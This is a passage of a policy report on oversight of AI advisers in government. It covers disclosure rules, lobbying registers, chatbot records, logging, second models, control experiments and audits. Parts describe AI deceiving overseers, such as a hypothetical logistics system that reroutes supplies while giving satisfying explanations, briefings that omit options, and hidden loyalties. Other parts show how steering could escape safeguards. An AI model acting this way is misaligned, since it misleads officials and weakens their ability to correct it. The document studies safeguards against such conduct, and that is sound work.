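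Organisations that use AI have a separate duty to label text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They do not need to label it if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Under guidelines the European Commission (2026) issued in July, the reviewer must understand the subject and examine the substance, including the facts. A grammar check or a review by another AI is not enough. The exception no longer applies if an AI makes a substantive change after the reviewer has approved the text.

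An AI-written article on an energy ministry's website therefore needs a label unless an official has properly reviewed it and the ministry takes responsibility for it. An internal briefing or a private letter to a member of parliament never needs one, because the rule covers only published text. The exception for reviewed text also relies on careful reviewers, and in the British writing experiments, warning people about the AI's effects did not make them edit its drafts more.

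National authorities can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. The maximum for an EU institution is €750,000. The guidelines themselves are not binding, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*.

Another part of the Act requires automatic logs from "high-risk" systems, including those intended to influence how people vote in elections or referendums. The European Parliament and Council have postponed these rules until 2 December 2027. Even then, this category will not cover an assistant that briefs members of parliament before they vote.

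### Registers of lobbyists and foreign agents

Lobbying registers record who is behind an argument. Foreign-agent registers do the same for people working on behalf of foreign governments or, in the United States, other foreign clients.

| Register | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| American lobbyists | Clients, spending, and the issues and bills involved | What lobbyists said, and campaigns that get the public to write |
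| British consultant lobbyists | Clients of hired lobbyists who contact ministers or the most senior officials | Lobbyists who work directly for a company, and what the contact was about |
| American foreign agents | Foreign clients, payments, activities and copies of the material distributed | Agents who hide the connection or qualify for an exemption |
| British foreign influence scheme | Arrangements with foreign powers to influence British politics | Domestic influence, and most of the texts used |

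Some of these rules depend on how long people work. Under American law, an employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least 20% of their working time for a client over three months. For a full-time employee, that is about 104 hours. If using an AI for research and drafting cut an employee's lobbying time from 150 hours to 15, they would no longer count as a lobbyist, even if legislators received the same amount of material. A threshold based on the number of contacts or texts would avoid this problem.

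*Defending against AI Lobbyists*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (Schneier on Security, 2023), recommends that people disclose self-interested advocacy whether or not they used AI. It also calls for tougher penalties for organisations that benefit when AI is used to impersonate constituents. An advantage of the disclosure rule is that nobody has to determine whether a machine wrote a letter.

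Governments could extend the registers to companies that supply AI advisers. A company whose model briefs the energy ministry might have to declare its investments in power stations, its main energy customers and any political instructions it gives the model. None of the four registers requires this.

A duty to register can help prosecutors even though someone who has secretly built a loyalty into an AI will not volunteer the information. Deliberately failing to register as a foreign agent is a crime in the United States, and Britain's registration scheme also has criminal penalties, so prosecutors can act on a hidden connection without proving that it changed a decision.

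### A minister's chatbot records

In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told an interviewer that he often used ChatGPT. The magazine *New Scientist* asked his department for his chatbot history under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request information that public bodies hold. The department refused to release the whole history because it included personal conversations, but it released the records of his official use after the magazine narrowed its request. The magazine reported on them in March.

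The records included ChatGPT's answers as well as Kyle's questions. The chatbot gave him ten reasons why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, including a lack of government support. That is a reasonable answer, but it also suits companies that sell AI. The records could not show whether ChatGPT would have answered an opponent of subsidies differently, or whether the answer affected policy. The department said that Kyle's use of the chatbot did not replace advice from officials.

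The release showed that a chatbot conversation can be a public record. But the magazine knew what to ask for only because Kyle had mentioned his habit. Individual members of parliament are not covered by the Act, so a similar request to a backbencher would have failed. Departments can also withhold information about policy they are still developing if they judge that secrecy better serves the public interest.

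### What outsiders cannot find out

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which examines how far public information can reveal an AI that is no longer under human control. They describe a threat they call institutional compromise, in which an organisation gives an AI legitimate access to its systems and the AI drifts from what the organisation wants.

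Bollinger and colleagues imagine a defence ministry's logistics system that spends six months rerouting supplies and making purchases its commanders did not intend, while giving explanations that satisfy its supervisors. Outsiders might notice that fewer suppliers were winning contracts, or that contract changes kept widening the system's role. Procurement databases and freedom of information requests can provide this evidence, often with decades of earlier records for comparison. Bollinger and colleagues rate such records as easy to obtain but only moderately useful for detection.

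They conclude that three questions can be answered only from inside the institution: whether the AI's recommendations match what the people in charge want, whether it has taken on more decisions than they meant to give it, and whether its explanations survive serious scrutiny. In the power station case, public records might show gas companies winning more licences, but only internal records could show whether the AI had left the wind companies' bids out of its briefings.

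Chatbot conversations that users share online are another source. Bollinger and colleagues describe a project that collected more than 183,000 of them and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, but ministers are unlikely to share their briefings this way.

Nobody has tested the research's methods on a confirmed loss of control, and the research excludes cases where a person deliberately misuses an AI. An AI with a secret loyalty would fall outside its scope, though the same internal records would help to expose one. The research also found a pattern that applies to any AI adviser. As a system proves useful, people check it less carefully and let it make decisions they never meant to hand over.

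### Keeping prompts and drafts

The simplest internal safeguard is to keep a record of what the AI received and produced. A useful record includes the official's request, any standing instructions, the model version, the documents the AI read, its full answer and any later edits. An auditor can then check the answer against the documents for options the AI left out. The auditor should work outside the department, because the results may embarrass it.

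Storing the records costs little. If 10,000 officials each had 50 exchanges a day, averaging 2,000 words, they would produce a billion words a day, and a year's text would still fit on an ordinary hard disk. But reading one day's records would take about 8,700 people a full working day, so auditors have to choose what to read.

The record fails if an official uses a private phone or somebody changes the log. To guard against changes, the department can calculate a short code from each day's log and send it to an independent archive. If anyone later altered the log, it would no longer produce the same code, and nobody can work out the log's contents from the code alone. This does not help if the log was false from the start, so separate software, not the AI, should record the exchanges.

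### A second model

An official can also ask a model from another company to list the options before seeing the first model's answer. The second model needs the original documents, because the first model's summary may have left something out. The department should keep both answers and the official's reasons for choosing between them, so that a senior official or auditor can review any disagreements. The second answer costs little, but resolving a serious disagreement may take hours.

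Two models may make the same mistake, and a model asked to find problems will usually find some. Cameron and Gordon describe a similar difficulty in American courts. A judge on a three-judge panel can dissent to alert the Supreme Court to a ruling it may want to reverse. But if the judge objects to even small departures from the Court's views, the Court may start to ignore the dissents. An official who gets ten objections to every briefing will probably start to ignore them too.

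### Human opponents

In a 1972 article, the political scientist Alexander George proposed "multiple advocacy" for American foreign policy. Advisers who favour different options argue for them in front of the president, and a neutral official makes sure each side gets a fair hearing. George thought this would work only if the president supported the process, there was enough time for debate, and the advisers had comparable information, skills and influence.

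For the power station, one team could argue for gas, another for wind and a third for repairing the old station. Each would submit a written case and reply to the others, and the minister would record why she chose one. The neutral official would check that nobody had suppressed a serious option. This might take several people a week or more, so it makes sense only for major decisions. AI could help a small team match the research of a larger one, but if all three teams used the same model, that model could influence every side of the debate.

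Assigned opponents may also be less useful than people who really disagree. In an experiment Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001, groups came up with more and better solutions when one member sincerely disagreed than when somebody played devil's advocate. A minister would do better to find an official who prefers wind than to ask one who prefers gas to argue for it.

### Decisions made without AI

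None of these safeguards measures how much the AI changes decisions. To measure that, a department needs to make some decisions without the AI. It could randomly choose half of its routine licence applications for officials to assess unaided. If gas companies got approval in 50% of those cases and 60% of the cases decided with AI, the department would have evidence that the AI was helping them. Statisticians should do the comparison, and they would need nearly 400 cases in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably.

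The difference would not prove a hidden aim, because the AI might have corrected the officials' bias against gas. Auditors would have to read a sample of the cases to find out. The main drawback is that officials would work more slowly, and possibly less well, on the unaided cases. The comparison would also fail if officials secretly used AI on those cases.

The comparison may also become less informative if officials lose skills they no longer practise. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of unaided examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the drop. But if officials' judgement declined similarly, the comparison would make the AI look better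 than it was.

Power station licences are too rare and too important for such an experiment. Instead, the minister could write down her preferred option and her reasons before seeing the AI's advice. The department could then see what she changed after reading it, but not whether a human adviser would have changed her mind too.

### Waiting periods

A legislator who receives a 200-page text 20 minutes before a vote has time to read about 16 pages. Reading all of it would take about four hours, and waiting periods give people that time. The rules of the US House of Representatives generally require the text of a bill to be available for 72 hours before a vote, and New York's constitution requires three days. Clerks can check the publication time and keep each version.

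An AI can also use the extra time, but it probably gains less from a third day than a member who has not yet read the bill. Every substantive change has to restart the waiting period, or someone with a fast AI can wait until the last hour and rewrite a clause. Waiting periods also fail when leaders can waive them. New York's governor can waive one by declaring an immediate vote necessary, and the US House can vote to set its rule aside.

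A wait of several weeks would also let the effect of a single conversation fade. A three-day wait would help less, and an AI adviser could repeat its arguments during either wait.

Schneier and Sanders oppose longer procedures as an answer to AI, because such procedures favour the status quo and do not weaken powerful groups. Delay can also help someone who is steering a decision, for example by pushing the vote back until the old power station is about to close. A short waiting period set in advance is harder to exploit than one that a chair can extend at will.

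### Privacy and overseers who use AI

Saved AI conversations may contain constituents' medical details, or a minister's doubts about her own government's policy. If officials expect every question to appear in a newspaper, they may stop asking useful ones or move to private accounts. Informal records disappear easily, as the UK's Covid inquiry found when it struggled to obtain WhatsApp messages that ministers had deleted or lost.

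The records could also help someone manipulate a vote, because members' questions to an AI would show which arguments worry them and which compromises they might accept. Party whips and covert agenda-setters would value that information. Parliament should therefore keep its members' records separate from the government's, and auditors should have to give a reason before opening them.

Sealing all records for decades would protect privacy, but it would prevent the complaints that fire-alarm oversight depends on. A department could promptly publish which model it used for a decision and for what purpose, give auditors immediate access to the conversations, and release the conversations to the public a few years later with personal details removed.

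Auditors who have to search a billion words a day will probably use AI. It should not be the model that wrote the briefings, and even if it comes from a different company, auditors need to know how much they are missing. Airport security services test their staff by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Auditors could mix briefings with known omissions in with the real ones. If the audit found only 12 of 20, a clean report on the real briefings could be trusted only to a limited extent.

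The table matches each channel of influence with the safeguards that seem most useful against it.

| Channel | Safeguards | Evidence they leave | How steering could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private conversations with an AI | Kept conversations and a waiting period before the vote | What the AI told each person, and when | Politicians use private accounts |
| Speeches | Kept drafts and clearance by someone who does not rely on the same model | Who added each claim or commitment | The AI influenced the speaker before drafting began |
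| Agendas and amendments | Early publication and a second model's list of options | Late changes, and options somebody dropped | Both models miss the same option |
| Briefings | Kept source documents, human opponents and decisions without AI | Omissions, and differences between aided and unaided decisions | Every adviser uses the same AI |
| Apparent public opinion | Lobbying registers and checks with supposed senders | Who paid, and who denies writing | The operator is abroad, or real people agree to send the AI's text |
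| One model advising many offices | A public register of tools and pooled records | Which offices rely on the model, and any shared lean | Offices use it without registering it |
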